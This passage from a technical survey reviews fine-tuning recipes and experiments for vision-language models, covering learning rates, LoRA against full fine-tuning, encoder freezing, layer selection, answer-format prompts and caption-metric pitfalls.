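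Beyer and colleagues rank image size as the most important setting for a transfer, ahead of the number of epochs and the learning rate. It also has to be chosen before fine-tuning starts, because the 224-pixel model improved when they fine-tuned it on 448-pixel images but remained well behind the version with extra pretraining at that size.

### Recipes from 2026

Developers of large open models still disagree about when a language model should first receive images. Qwen3-VL had about two trillion tokens of joint training before SFT. NVIDIA's Super, the larger of the two models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), instead starts from a text-only base model. SFT turns it into a VLM while also teaching reasoning, chat and the use of software tools. Super has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token.

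NVIDIA trains Super's vision and language components together. The learning rate rises to 1 × 10⁻⁵ and then stays constant. The batch size of 32 can't be compared directly with LLaVA-1.5's 128, because each of the 32 items is a packed sequence of up to 524,288 tokens containing many examples. NVIDIA equates 100 packed sequences with about 9,100 original records, so one batch holds roughly 2,900 records.

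After SFT, NVIDIA uses reinforcement learning and a form of distillation. It trains several specialist copies of the model, including ones for reasoning, chat, video and visual tool use. The main model then generates responses to prompts from each area, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist. The released model's benchmark scores therefore reflect much more than its SFT.

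The Korean company NAVER also adds images during SFT. In *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), it first teaches the model to follow text instructions, then extends it to images, and then applies reinforcement learning. The vision encoder comes from Qwen2.5-VL and stays trainable throughout so that it can learn Korean script, landmarks and cultural objects. NAVER also limits images to 1920 by 1080 pixels, which required about 53% fewer GPU-hours than Qwen2.5-VL's much higher limit and gave comparable scores.

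A more cautious approach to the encoder appears in *WeVisOne-VL* (2026), which describes a model that can also mark the exact pixels of an object. SFT has three stages:

- For 13,000 steps only the language model trains, at 2 × 10⁻⁵.
- For 8,995 steps the whole VLM trains. The language model and connector have a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the encoder has one of 5 × 10⁻⁷.
- For 9,062 steps a new network that draws the pixel masks joins the training. The encoder's rate rises to 5 × 10⁻⁶, and the language model changes mainly through LoRA.

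A tenfold lower learning rate limits how much the encoder's pretrained features can change, while still letting them adapt. The 593 steps of reinforcement learning that follow update only the language model. NVIDIA similarly froze the vision modules when it trained its video specialist model with reinforcement learning.

Clark and colleagues train Molmo2 in three stages, without reinforcement learning. They first pretrain it for 32,000 steps on a mixture of 60% image captioning, 30% pointing at objects and 10% text. They train all the weights, with separate learning rates for the encoder, connector and language model. SFT then takes 30,000 steps, followed by another 2,000 on the same data to train the model to handle longer inputs.

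The Molmo2 SFT mixture contains about 9.3 million examples from 104 datasets. Clark and colleagues group these into seven categories and set each category's share by hand after trial runs. Within a category, they sample in proportion to the square root of dataset size, so a dataset 100 times as large as another supplies only ten times as many examples. They reduce the share of video questions because scores on those benchmarks level off quickly, and raise the share of video pointing because the model learns it slowly. Text-only examples make up 9.1%, to preserve the model's language ability.

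*From Pixels to Words* (2026) uses about four million single-image, one million multi-image and one million video examples for SFT, and trains the entire model. Placed side by side, the recipes differ most in the treatment of the encoder and in what comes after SFT:

| Model | Parts trained in SFT | SFT data | Language model's learning rate | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA (2023) | Connector, language model | 158,000 examples | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Nothing |
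| LLaVA-1.5 (2023) | Connector, language model | 665,000 examples | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Nothing |
| PaliGemma on COCO (2024) | All | 113,287 images, five captions each | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Nothing |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 (2025) | All | 22 million examples plus FineVision | – | Separate reinforcement learning version planned |
| Molmo2 (2026) | – | 9.3 million examples | – | Nothing beyond SFT on longer inputs |
| HyperCLOVA X 32B Think (2026) | All | Text first, then images | – | Reinforcement learning |
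| From Pixels to Words (2026) | All | About 6 million examples | – | Nothing |
| LoopVL (2026) | Connector, language model | 16.81 billion tokens | – | Reinforcement learning |
| WeVisOne-VL (2026) | Language model, then all | 31,057 steps | 2 × 10⁻⁵, then 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | Vision and language components | Packed sequences of up to 524,288 tokens | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |

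The learning rates in the table differ by at most a factor of four, although the models range from under three billion to 120 billion parameters, so the learning rate is one of the safer settings to copy. The recipes differ more on whether to freeze the encoder.

### How outside teams adapt released models

An outside team normally starts from a finished assistant and has far less data. *RECAP* (2026), a study of visual reasoning, used about 50,000 SFT examples for each model. The researchers had each model answer questions with known answers and kept the correct responses. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and InternVL3-8B at 1 × 10⁻⁵, for three epochs each. These runs took 12 to 14 GPU-days. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, they switched to LoRA, raised the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁴ and trained for two epochs, which took 60 GPU-days.

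Three smaller projects use almost identical LoRA settings. *MoLE* (2026) fine-tunes Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 63,000 examples as a baseline for a new reasoning method. *RefCaptioner* (2026) adapts Qwen3-VL-8B to write video captions that refer to people and objects in reference images. *EvenVLM* (2026) teaches a model to answer questions in Even, an endangered language of northeastern Siberia, using only 1,908 question-answer pairs.

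All three recipes freeze the encoder, use a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁴ and process eight examples per update. Their LoRA ranks are 16, 64 and 64, and α is always twice the rank, so the LoRA correction is multiplied by 2. Keeping this ratio fixed when changing the rank avoids the problem in Qian and colleagues' comparison, where a higher rank also meant a smaller multiplier.

The LoRA learning rate is five to ten times the usual rate for full fine-tuning, probably because the correction starts at zero and has few trainable parameters, so it needs larger steps to change the model by a similar amount. WeVisOne-VL is an exception, using LoRA with a rate of only 5 × 10⁻⁶, but it had already had 22,000 steps of ordinary SFT.

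*EvenVLM* also shows the limits of copying settings. Three epochs on 1,908 pairs allowed only about 720 updates, and the loss fell from 10.2 to 6.1. If the loss is the usual average per token, the trained model still gives the correct token a typical probability of about 0.2%. The developers blame the small dataset but report that the model acquired basic abilities. Teaching a model a language it barely knows requires much more data than adapting a skill it already has, for which a few thousand examples can be enough.

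### A default recipe

The settings below suit a team that wants to adapt a released VLM to one captioning or question-answering task. They combine the recipes above, but nobody has tested this exact combination, so they are only a starting point.

| Setting | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Parts trained | Attention and feed-forward layers of the language model | Language model and connector, with or without the encoder |
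| Learning rate | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Rank and α | Rank 16 to 64, α twice the rank | Not applicable |
| Batch size | 8 or more | 128 to 256, or less for a small dataset |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 for a large mixture, 3 to 10 for one task |
| Schedule | 3% warm-up, then cosine decay | 3% warm-up, then cosine decay |

Before training, the team should check that a person can answer the questions from images at the size the model will receive, and choose a larger size if not. The training prompts should match the prompts that users will send, and the answers should have the form that the scoring rule expects. The loss should cover only the answers.

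A large batch size taken from a published recipe may leave a small project with hardly any training. With 5,000 examples and three epochs, a batch size of 8 gives 1,875 updates, but a batch size of 256 gives only 59, about two of which are warm-up.

A team also needs examples held out of training, both to measure the original model and to choose when to stop. *RefCaptioner* measures validation loss after each epoch and keeps the version with the lowest loss. The task's own score is a better criterion when it takes little compute to calculate, because the loss can improve without making answers more correct. If the first run disappoints, Beyer and colleagues' ranking suggests changing the number of epochs before the learning rate. Their default, with a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and at most ten epochs, came within 2.5% of the individually tuned result on 37 of 43 tests. The largest shortfall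 was in captioning scientific figures, where the default scored 60% below the tuned result.

### Why recipes are weak evidence about causes

A successful recipe shows that a set of choices works together, but rarely which of them mattered. For example, the eight-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 beats Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 18 of 27 benchmarks, but it also has a different vision encoder, a newer language model and different data at every stage. SFT may have contributed a lot to the lead or nothing. The lead is also small, as the two models' averages differ by two points on general question answering and by less than one in the other three categories.

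Data counts can also be misleading because they usually leave out the data used to pretrain a model's components. Liu and colleagues put LLaVA-1.5's training data at 1.2 million examples, which covers alignment and SFT but not the training of CLIP or Vicuna. PaliGemma's encoder had processed 40 billion image-text pairs before joint training began on a billion examples. Repeating either recipe with weaker pretrained components would probably produce a weaker model.

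Developers vary widely in how much they disclose. The LLaVA-OneVision-1.5 project has released its data, code and weights. Google released PaliGemma's weights and training code, but some of the pretraining data remain private, so outsiders can repeat the transfers but not the whole process. The developers of the strongest closed models publish neither their training data nor their code. According to Clark and colleagues, the developers of the strongest open-weight models either keep their data or recipe secret or train on the outputs of closed VLMs.

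Even a well-documented dataset can contain text written by closed models. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's original examples. Clark and colleagues avoided closed VLMs when they built the Molmo2 data, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 used written captions to draft answers to some of the questions, and human annotators accepted or corrected those answers. Anyone can inspect this text, but it is much harder to trace an error in it back through the model that wrote it.

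## Experiments on which weights to train, and what changes inside

To find out which parts of a training recipe matter, researchers train the same model repeatedly and change one thing each time. Google's PaliGemma teams ran many of these experiments. Other researchers have compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, or examined which of the language model's layers use the image.

### Freezing parts and changing the connector

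Beyer and colleagues tested freezing parts of PaliGemma during its joint image-text training, before SFT. They trained each version on 100 million examples, then fine-tuned it on the usual tasks. Freezing the language model significantly lowered the average score after fine-tuning, while freezing the vision encoder made no difference.

On held-out pretraining examples, the version with a trainable encoder was much better than the one with a frozen encoder at predicting answers that depend on where things are. Contrastive training like CLIP's teaches an encoder little about position, but tasks such as captioning and detection can teach it more. Later fine-tuning may have let the frozen-encoder version catch up, since it normally updated all the weights.

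The team also tried replacing one part's pretrained weights with random ones before training. Scores dropped dramatically whichever part they reset, so starting from good components matters far more than whether the encoder is frozen.

For SFT itself, the evidence comes from PaliGemma's search for the best settings on each task, which included the option of freezing the encoder. At the smallest image size, the chosen settings left the encoder trainable for 27 of 31 tasks, including COCO captioning and VQAv2. The exceptions were a set of science questions and three video tasks. This favours a trainable encoder as the default for PaliGemma, but the search didn't measure how much freezing would have lowered scores on the 27 tasks.

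The connector experiment varied two things: the number of layers in the connector, and whether the rest of the model trained with it during joint training. The scores are averages after fine-tuning:

| Parts trained in joint training | One-layer connector | Two-layer connector |
|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Connector only | 70.7 | 69.7 |

One-layer and two-layer connectors performed equally well when the whole model was trained. When only the connector was trained, the average score was about seven points lower, and a second layer didn't help. LLaVA-1.5 popularised two-layer connectors, but this result gives no reason to add a layer to a model like PaliGemma. Given enough joint training, the language model can probably adapt to whatever a simple connector produces.

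Another of these experiments shows that early loss can mislead. PaliGemma has extra tokens for image coordinates, and each needs a starting vector. Starting these vectors near the average of the existing token vectors gave a much lower loss at first, but the advantage disappeared after about a thousand steps. Small random starting values led to a lower final loss and better results at outlining objects.

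### When the default settings fail

PaliGemma's default setting fell more than 2.5% short of the tuned result on only six of 43 tests. On COCO captioning, the CIDEr score fell only from 141.9 to 141.7, and on VQAv2 validation questions accuracy fell from 82.1 to 81.9. The six tests with larger shortfalls have something in common:

| Test | Shortfall with the default | Epochs in the tuned setting |
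|---|---|---|
| ChartQA, human-written questions about charts | 3.2% | 30 |
| RefCOCO, outlining a described object | 4.8% | 100 |
| RefCOCOg, the same with longer descriptions | 5.8% | 100 |
| ScienceQA, science questions | 6.7% | 20 |
| RefCOCO+, descriptions without location words | 10.7% | 100 |
| SciCap, captions for scientific figures | 60.5% | 80 |

All six come from tasks whose tuned setting trained for more than ten epochs, the default's limit. The tuned settings for RefCOCO and SciCap also had a higher learning rate, dropout and label smoothing, so longer training isn't the whole explanation. Some other tasks were also tuned to more than ten epochs but lost little under the limit. Still, a team whose task involves unusual output, such as object outlines or the clipped style of figure captions, should try a much longer run before concluding that the model can't learn it.

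### Learning rates for larger models

The default learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ is less reliable for larger models. In *PaliGemma 2*, Steiner, Pinto and colleagues (2024) attached the same vision encoder to three sizes of a newer language model, making VLMs with 3, 10 and 28 billion parameters. For each task they kept PaliGemma's other settings and tried seven learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 3 × 10⁻⁵.

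The results below are validation scores at the smallest image size. Answering OKVQA's questions about photographs, such as what type of race a picture shows, requires outside knowledge.

| Task | Model size | Best score | Rate giving the best score | Score at 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Score at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OKVQA | 3B | 57.6 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| OKVQA | 10B | 61.3 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 55.6 | 44.1 |
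| OKVQA | 28B | 65.4 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 56.8 | 46.4 |
| VQAv2 | 3B | 82.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 81.9 | 79.6 |
| VQAv2 | 28B | 84.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ or 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 82.0 | 79.7 |
| COCO captions | 3B | 147.2 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 147.0 | 142.0 |
| COCO captions | 28B | 149.5 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ or 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 145.3 | 145.7 |
| SciCap | 3B | 148.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 138.8 | 148.1 |
| SciCap | 28B | 141.7 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 140.1 | 141.7 |

On OKVQA, the largest model scored 19 points lower at the highest learning rate tested than at its best one. At the highest rate, it scored slightly below the smallest model, despite having nine times as many parameters. At the usual rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵, it still scored 8.6 points below its best. COCO captioning was much less sensitive to the learning rate, with a drop of about four points on a scale where good scores are near 150.

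A likely reason is that OKVQA depends on knowledge the language model already has, and its 9,009 training examples are too few to restore what large updates disturb. COCO's training captions supply much more of what a model needs to score well. On SciCap, a learning rate that is too low can hurt instead. The 28-billion-parameter model scored 80.3 at the lowest rate and 141.7 at the highest, even though it trained for 80 epochs.

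Larger models generally did best at lower learning rates, but size isn't the only factor. The smallest PaliGemma 2 did best at lower rates than the original PaliGemma, which is about the same size. For full fine-tuning of a model with ten billion parameters or more, a sensible first search would cover 1 × 10⁻⁶, 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 1 × 10⁻⁵. If the score is still rising at one end, the search should continue in that direction.

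### LoRA against full fine-tuning

A fair comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning requires tuning the learning rate separately for each, because LoRA usually needs a higher one, and several runs, because the expected gap is small. The most careful comparisons use text-only models. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reviews them and describes a study which found that earlier reports of equal performance were often based on checkpoints (saved versions of the model) selected on the same data used for the final score. With separate data for selection and scoring, and 10 to 20 runs per method, LoRA scored 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points lower than full fine-tuning on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

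In another study in the same review, which trained the text model Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, LoRA performed worse than full fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64 but matched it at rank 256. The small VLM projects that use ranks of 16 to 64 may therefore be losing some accuracy.

A higher rank doesn't always help, though. In *Mixture of Cluster-Conditional LoRA Experts for Vision-Language Instruction Tuning*, Gou, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the LoRA rank from 8 to 64 on InstructBLIP, an early visual assistant. This gave LoRA eight times as many trainable parameters, but the average score over six benchmarks rose only from 60.0 to 60.7. ScienceQA improved by 4.6 points, while the other five benchmarks fell slightly on average.

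The team grouped similar instructions and trained a separate LoRA correction for each group, plus one shared by all. This raised the average to 63.3 with fewer trainable parameters than the rank-64 version. The tasks seem to have interfered with each other in that case, and extra rank did little to fix this.

Direct comparisons on VLMs are harder to interpret. *Efficient Multimodal Planning Agent for Visual Question-Answering* (2026) reports comparable results from LoRA and full fine-tuning on its target task, although the fully tuned model then failed to answer ordinary visual questions properly. In *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026), LoRA beat full fine-tuning of Qwen3-VL-8B on captioning, question answering and reasoning, with three runs per method. But full fine-tuning also trained the encoder, which the LoRA version froze, and both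 versions learned from rewards on unlabelled images rather than from example answers. LoRA's advantage may therefore have come from protecting the encoder from a noisy training signal, and that protection matters less in SFT with reliable answers.

The encoder was also the problem in *A Reverse Sign Language Dictionary* (2026), which trained a model to describe signs in video from about 800 different clips. Fully tuning the encoder at the learning rate used for LoRA made the model give the same caption for all 200 test clips. At a rate low enough to avoid this, full tuning of the encoder beat LoRA by nine percentage points. But the low rate also applied to the language model's LoRA correction and slowed its learning, which lowered the score by 15 points. LoRA on the encoder at the higher rate worked better overall.

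The result is stronger evidence against giving the encoder the same learning rate as the rest of the model than against training the whole encoder. It suggests trying a separate, lower rate for the encoder, as WeVisOne-VL does. The experiment used too few clips to show much about larger datasets.

On a task with thousands of clean examples, LoRA can reasonably be expected to score within a point or two of well-tuned full fine-tuning. A badly chosen learning rate can lower the score by several times that much. A team with limited computing power will therefore often gain more by trying several learning rates with LoRA than by running full fine-tuning once.

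### Adapting only the visual tokens

LoRA normally applies its correction at every position in the sequence, including the prompt and the answer. Luo, Logeswaran and colleagues (2025), in *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads*, asked how much of that is necessary. Their method, Image-LoRA, starts from a simple rearrangement. If X holds the vectors at all positions, W is a fixed weight matrix and ΔW is the LoRA correction, then:

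X(W + ΔW) = XW + XΔW

The second term adds something to each position separately, so the software can add it at the visual tokens and skip it everywhere else.

Image-LoRA also limits its changes to the values computed in attention. Each layer has several attention heads, which can pass different information between positions. For each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value. When a text token attends to the image, its query and the image's keys determine which patches it draws on, and the image's values determine what information it gets from them. Changing the queries at the visual tokens would have no effect on the text tokens within the same layer.

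Finally, Luo and colleagues restrict training to a small subset of the heads. To choose them, they attach a tiny trial correction to every head and measure how steeply the task loss changes with it. They pick heads with steep slopes but avoid heads that are too similar to each other. This selects 28 of the 112 key-value heads in the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and 80 of 640 in the 72-billion-parameter version.

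One experiment compared Image-LoRA with standard LoRA on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model must find the right place to click in a screenshot. The training set had 1,000 examples and the test set 581. Resizing the screenshots changed the number of visual tokens, while the text stayed at about 850 tokens.

| Average visual tokens | 7B, untuned | 7B, standard LoRA | 7B, Image-LoRA | 72B, standard LoRA | 72B, Image-LoRA |
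|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,195 | 22.38 | 37.18 | 37.35 | 58.18 | 58.35 |
| 3,367 | 14.97 | 30.12 | 30.98 | 54.04 | 55.94 |
| 2,534 | 8.95 | 25.30 | 24.44 | 50.60 | 50.09 |
| 1,677 | 9.12 | 20.48 | 18.24 | 40.45 | 36.49 |

At the largest image size, Image-LoRA beats standard LoRA by one test example on each model. With the fewest visual tokens, it trails by 13 examples on the smaller model and 23 on the larger one. It therefore roughly matches standard LoRA when visual tokens make up most of the input and falls behind when there are fewer of them.

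The result also holds outside screenshots. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, Image-LoRA scored 86.22 and standard LoRA 86.27, even though the input had only slightly more visual than text tokens. On a set of questions about videos, Image-LoRA scored 78.4 and standard LoRA 78.0. Much of what LoRA teaches a VLM on these tasks can therefore come from changing the information the language model gets from the image, without directly changing how it processes text.

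Choosing particular heads matters less than correcting only the values. At the largest screenshot size, correcting the values in 28 randomly chosen heads raised the score to 34.42, achieving about 80% of the gain from the selected heads. Correcting the keys instead of the values gave only 29.60.

Image-LoRA reduces total compute by only about 0.1% on the largest screenshots. It cuts the operations needed for the correction from 77 billion to 16 billion per example, but that count excludes the frozen model, which needs roughly 70 trillion operations to process the same input once. A more useful property is that the model behaves exactly as before on inputs without an image. One practical drawback is that the correction can't be merged into the weights, as an ordinary LoRA correction can, because it applies only to some positions.

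Luo and colleagues compared Image-LoRA only with standard LoRA at rank 8, so their results don't show that it matches full fine-tuning.

### Where the language model uses the image

If correcting the visual tokens is often enough, it helps to know where in the language model those tokens matter. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction*, Palacios, Basile and colleagues (2026) investigated this in several open VLMs. They used interventions to change the computation and measured the damage, and they used probes to test what information a layer contains.

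One intervention makes the visual tokens skip a range of layers, by copying them past those layers unchanged and stopping text tokens from attending to them there. A second, attention knockout, leaves the visual tokens to be processed as usual but blocks text tokens from attending to them, by setting the relevant attention scores to −∞. If skipping a range of layers hurts performance but knockout in the same range doesn't, those layers must be processing the image without yet passing information about it to the text tokens.

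When image tokens skipped the first six layers, average performance on six benchmarks stayed above 90% of normal. When they skipped about half of the layers, the models did no better than with no image at all. Skipping five consecutive layers did the most damage around layer 8 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, layer 12 in InternVL2-8B and layer 16 in LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-4B, out of 32 to 36 layers. For text tokens, skipping only a few early layers made performance collapse. Early layers assemble pieces of words into concepts, and visual tokens apparently don't need that step.

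OneVision also has a range, from about layer 6 to layer 12, where skipping hurts but knockout does not. The model seems to process the image in these layers before passing information from it to the text. In LLaVA, both steps happen in the same layers.

In one probe, the researchers turned image classification into ten-option questions and shuffled the letters, so that "dog" might be option A in one question and C in another. At each layer, they took the vector at the last prompt token and measured what share of its 30 nearest neighbours came from questions about the same class. In LLaVA this share peaked at 0.9 around layer 12, then fell below 0.4 in later layers as the vectors regrouped by the letter of the correct answer. The middle layers thus represent what the picture shows, and the later ones turn that into the required output.

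The team then measured what visual instruction tuning changes. They gave each model the same question twice, once with the image and once with a caption in its place, and compared the two sets of vectors using a measure called information imbalance:

Δ = (2/N²) · (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_N)

For each of the N questions, the software finds the nearest neighbour among the image versions, and r is that neighbour's rank among the caption versions, where 1 means it is the nearest there too. A Δ near 0 means the two versions group questions the same way, and a Δ of 1 means the groupings are unrelated. After instruction tuning, Δ was lowest in the middle layers, where images and captions with the same content now had similar neighbours.

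In a separate measurement on LLaVA, which used the vectors of the visual tokens themselves, tuning changed the middle layers most but also changed the early layers substantially. It reduced the imbalance between the middle layers for the image and those for the text from 0.47 to 0.33, or 30%. Between the early layers for each, the imbalance fell from 0.56 to 0.44, or 21%.

Other studies disagree about where image and text representations converge. Palacios and colleagues cite some that find matching representations as early as the first layer and others that find them converging only in late layers. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Similarity measures can detect that a visual token resembles a related word in layer 1 even if the model would answer just as well without processing the image there. Interventions are better evidence of which layers the answer depends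 on.

### Training only the middle layers

Palacios and colleagues also repeated visual instruction tuning with most of the language model frozen. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they trained layers 6 to 16, which is 11 of 32, and in OneVision-4B layers 8 to 25, which is half of 36. For comparison, they trained all the other layers and froze the middle ones. The connector trained in every version, and OneVision's encoder did too. The table gives scores and training time as percentages of those for full fine-tuning:

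| | LLaVA, middle layers | LLaVA, other layers | OneVision, middle layers | OneVision, other layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 98.2 | 92.5 | 101.2 | 98.5 |
| Open-ended questions | 100.2 | 95.0 | 99.1 | 95.0 |
| Captioning | 98.5 | 97.1 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
| All benchmarks | 98.9 | 93.7 | 100.4 | 98.0 |
| Training time | 86.1 | 92.4 | 75.7 | 79.0 |

For question answering, training only the middle layers works almost as well as training the whole model. For captioning, the results are mixed: OneVision did slightly better with the middle layers frozen. Captions are longer than most answers and have to match a certain style, which may depend more on the late layers that prepare the output. A team that mainly wants captions has little reason to train only the middle layers.

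The middle layers had the biggest advantage on benchmarks that depend most on the image. Palacios and colleagues measured this dependence as the share of its score a model loses when they remove the image. OneVision-8B, for example, scores 82.0 on VQAv2 with the image and 40.4 without it, a loss of 51%. On ScienceQA it loses 26%. Across 18 benchmarks, the correlation between this measure and the middle layers' advantage was about 0.5.

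The comparison also shows that SFT can work well even with a poor choice of weights. Training the "wrong" half of OneVision still recovered 98% of the full result. One explanation is that OneVision's long middle stage of training on captioned images left less for SFT to do. LLaVA has no such stage and lost more when the middle layers were frozen.

Training time fell by 14% for LLaVA and 24% for OneVision. These reductions are smaller than the share of frozen layers might suggest because the error signal still has to pass back through those layers to reach the connector.

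### How far the findings apply to larger models

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, though three of the studies include larger ones. The learning rate is the clearest example of a setting that should not be copied from small models to larger ones. On OKVQA, the best rate for PaliGemma 2 at 10 billion parameters was a third of the best rate at 3 billion. Image-LoRA's results were more consistent across model sizes, with the same pattern of gains and losses at 7 and 72 billion parameters.

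Palacios and colleagues tested the middle-layer finding on Llama-3.2-Vision-90B, which takes in the image through separate cross-attention layers placed at intervals through the language model, much as Flamingo does. The model kept 103.5% of its normal performance across the tested benchmarks with only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 switched on, and 39.5% with only the others on. This supports the idea that large models also use the image mainly in a middle range of layers, although the range is wide. But the researchers switched layers off in a finished model and didn't train any, so the test can't show that fine-tuning the middle layers alone would work at that size.

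Image-LoRA trained the heads with the most influence on the loss, and in both sizes of Qwen2.5-VL these were spread across the early, middle and late layers. Finding the right place to click may need visual detail from earlier layers than answering a general question does. The best layers to train may therefore depend on the task and the model as well as on size.

Some of the newest models differ even more from the ones tested. Nemotron 3.5 Super activates only a tenth of its parameters for each token, and Qwen3-VL adds image features directly to the language model's first three layers. Freezing all but the middle layers in Qwen3-VL would freeze the layers that receive those features, and the experiments on LLaVA and OneVision can't show how much that would hurt performance.

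## Experiments on the example pairs: answer format, quantity and mixture

A model learns from SFT examples how to answer as well as what to answer. Researchers have varied the prompts, the number of examples and the source of the answers. In one case, adding one sentence to the prompts raised a score more than a new connector did.

### Asking for a short answer

InstructBLIP was trained on a mixture of natural conversations and question-answering datasets with very short answers. It answered "yes" when a user gave it a photograph and asked, "Is this unusual? Please explain in detail."

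Liu and colleagues, who studied this failure while building LLaVA-1.5, give two reasons for it. First, prompts of the form "Q: (question) A:" didn't indicate how long the answer should be. SFT teaches a model to match the frequencies in its training data, so if most prompts in this form have short answers, plain decoding will almost always produce a short answer. Second, InstructBLIP's training updated only the connector, so the visual tokens had to signal the length of the answer to a frozen language model. Liu and colleagues suspect that the connector was too small to do this properly.

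The original LLaVA, by contrast, was trained on conversations, so it answered in full sentences, which score nothing under VQAv2's exact matching. It also tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions, because its training data contained few such questions.

The LLaVA-1.5 team added the sentence "Answer the question using a single word or phrase." to the end of short-answer questions. They asked for the option's letter in multiple-choice questions and for one sentence in captioning examples, and left conversations unchanged. Because the prompt now indicated which kind of answer to give, the model could learn both short and conversational answers without a conflict.

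The team made its changes one at a time and tested the model after each. MME has yes/no questions, GQA has questions with short answers, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions whose answers GPT-4 grades.

| Change, added to those above it | MME | GQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original LLaVA, 7B | 809.6 | – | 25.5 |
| VQAv2 training data | 1197.0 | 47.0 | 27.7 |
| Format sentence | 1323.8 | 46.8 | 26.3 |
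| Two-layer connector | 1355.2 | 47.3 | 27.8 |
| Questions on outside knowledge and on text in images | 1377.6 | 50.0 | 29.6 |
| Questions about regions of an image | 1426.5 | 50.3 | 30.8 |
| Larger images | 1450 | 51.4 | 30.3 |
| GQA training data | 1469.2 | 62.0 | 30.7 |
| Text-only conversations | 1510.7 | 62.0 | 31.1 |
| 13B language model | 1531.3 | 63.3 | 36.1 |

Adding the VQAv2 data raised the MME score by 387 points, and adding the sentence specifying the answer format raised it by another 127, more than any later change. By Liu and colleagues' own figures, about a quarter of the combined rise to 1323.8 came from the format sentence, though they credit all of it to "merely including VQAv2". The sentence didn't improve the GQA score, and the MM-Vet score fell by 1.4 points. Adding GQA's own training data raised the GQA score by 10.6 points but the MM-Vet score by only 0.4, so a large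 gain on one benchmark can come with little improvement on others. The team tested the changes in only one order, and each could have had a different effect in another order.

The model had much of its ability to follow a format before SFT. After alignment alone, it answered a question about a man's shirt with "The man is wearing a yellow shirt." With the format sentence added, it answered "Yellow."

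The ability also extends to formats that weren't in the training data. VizWiz contains questions from visually impaired people, some of which can't be answered from the photograph. When Liu and colleagues told the model to reply "Unanswerable" in such cases, its accuracy on these questions rose from 11.1% to 67.8%. A team should therefore measure the untuned model with a clear format instruction first, or it may credit SFT with a gain that the instruction alone would have produced.

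### Style and sight in caption scores

Captioning has a similar problem, and scores can change much more. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a study of data poisoning, fine-tuned two assistants on about 20,000 ordinary examples from COCO captions, VQAv2 and LLaVA's conversations, plus a small number of poisoned ones. It trained the language model and connector and froze the encoder.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | VQA accuracy before | VQA accuracy after |
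|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 37.6 | about 138 | 83.1 | 81.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 106.1 | about 126 | 76.7 | 75.2 |

Qwen2.5-VL's caption score more than tripled, but its accuracy on questions about the same kind of photograph fell by 1.4 points. If the model had become much better at recognising what is in a picture, it should have answered more questions correctly.

Most of the gain probably comes from a change of style. An assistant might describe the bus photograph as "The image shows a yellow city bus parked at the kerb, with a high-rise office block rising behind it." This is accurate, but it shares few word sequences with "A large bus sitting next to a very tall building," and the COCO version of CIDEr also penalises it for its length. A few thousand COCO captions are enough to teach a model to start with "A" and write about ten plain words. LLaVA-1.5's earlier training included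 22,000 one-sentence captions, which may be why it started higher and gained less. *BackdoorVLM* warns that CIDEr can shift a lot with response format and style.

This comparison has no clean control because all the fine-tuned models had some poisoned training data. However, Qwen2.5-VL's caption score stayed between 136 and 139 across all the attack methods, so the poison probably did not cause the rise.

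To separate changes in caption style from improvements in recognizing what is in the picture, a team could first show the untuned model a few COCO captions as examples and ask for a single plain sentence of about ten words. The difference between that score and the fine-tuned score is a better estimate of what training added. The team could also count invented objects using CHAIR, which measures either the share of captions that name an object missing from the picture or the share of all named objects that are missing. CHAIR doesn't depend on phrasing, but shorter captions have fewer chances to be wrong because they name fewer objects. The captions being compared should therefore be about the same length.

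### How many examples a task needs

Beyer and colleagues fine-tuned PaliGemma on 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096 examples of each task and compared the results with full-dataset training. Most tasks came within a relative 10% of the full-data score with 4,096 examples, and within 20% with 256. In many cases, even 64 examples gave a result good enough for a prototype.

Beyer and colleagues tried many learning rates, batch sizes and numbers of epochs, ran each setting with five random seeds, and reported the best result, so a team should not expect to match these figures in one run. The seed mattered a great deal on some tasks. Scores for outlining objects in RefCOCO ranged from 10% to 30%, and results varied even when only the order of the examples changed. The selected models did equally well on validation and test data, so the good runs weren't just lucky on one test set. With a few hundred examples,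 a team should run several seeds and choose between them on held-out data.

PaliGemma's joint training had already covered captioning, question answering and object outlines, so these figures don't apply to skills that are new to a model.

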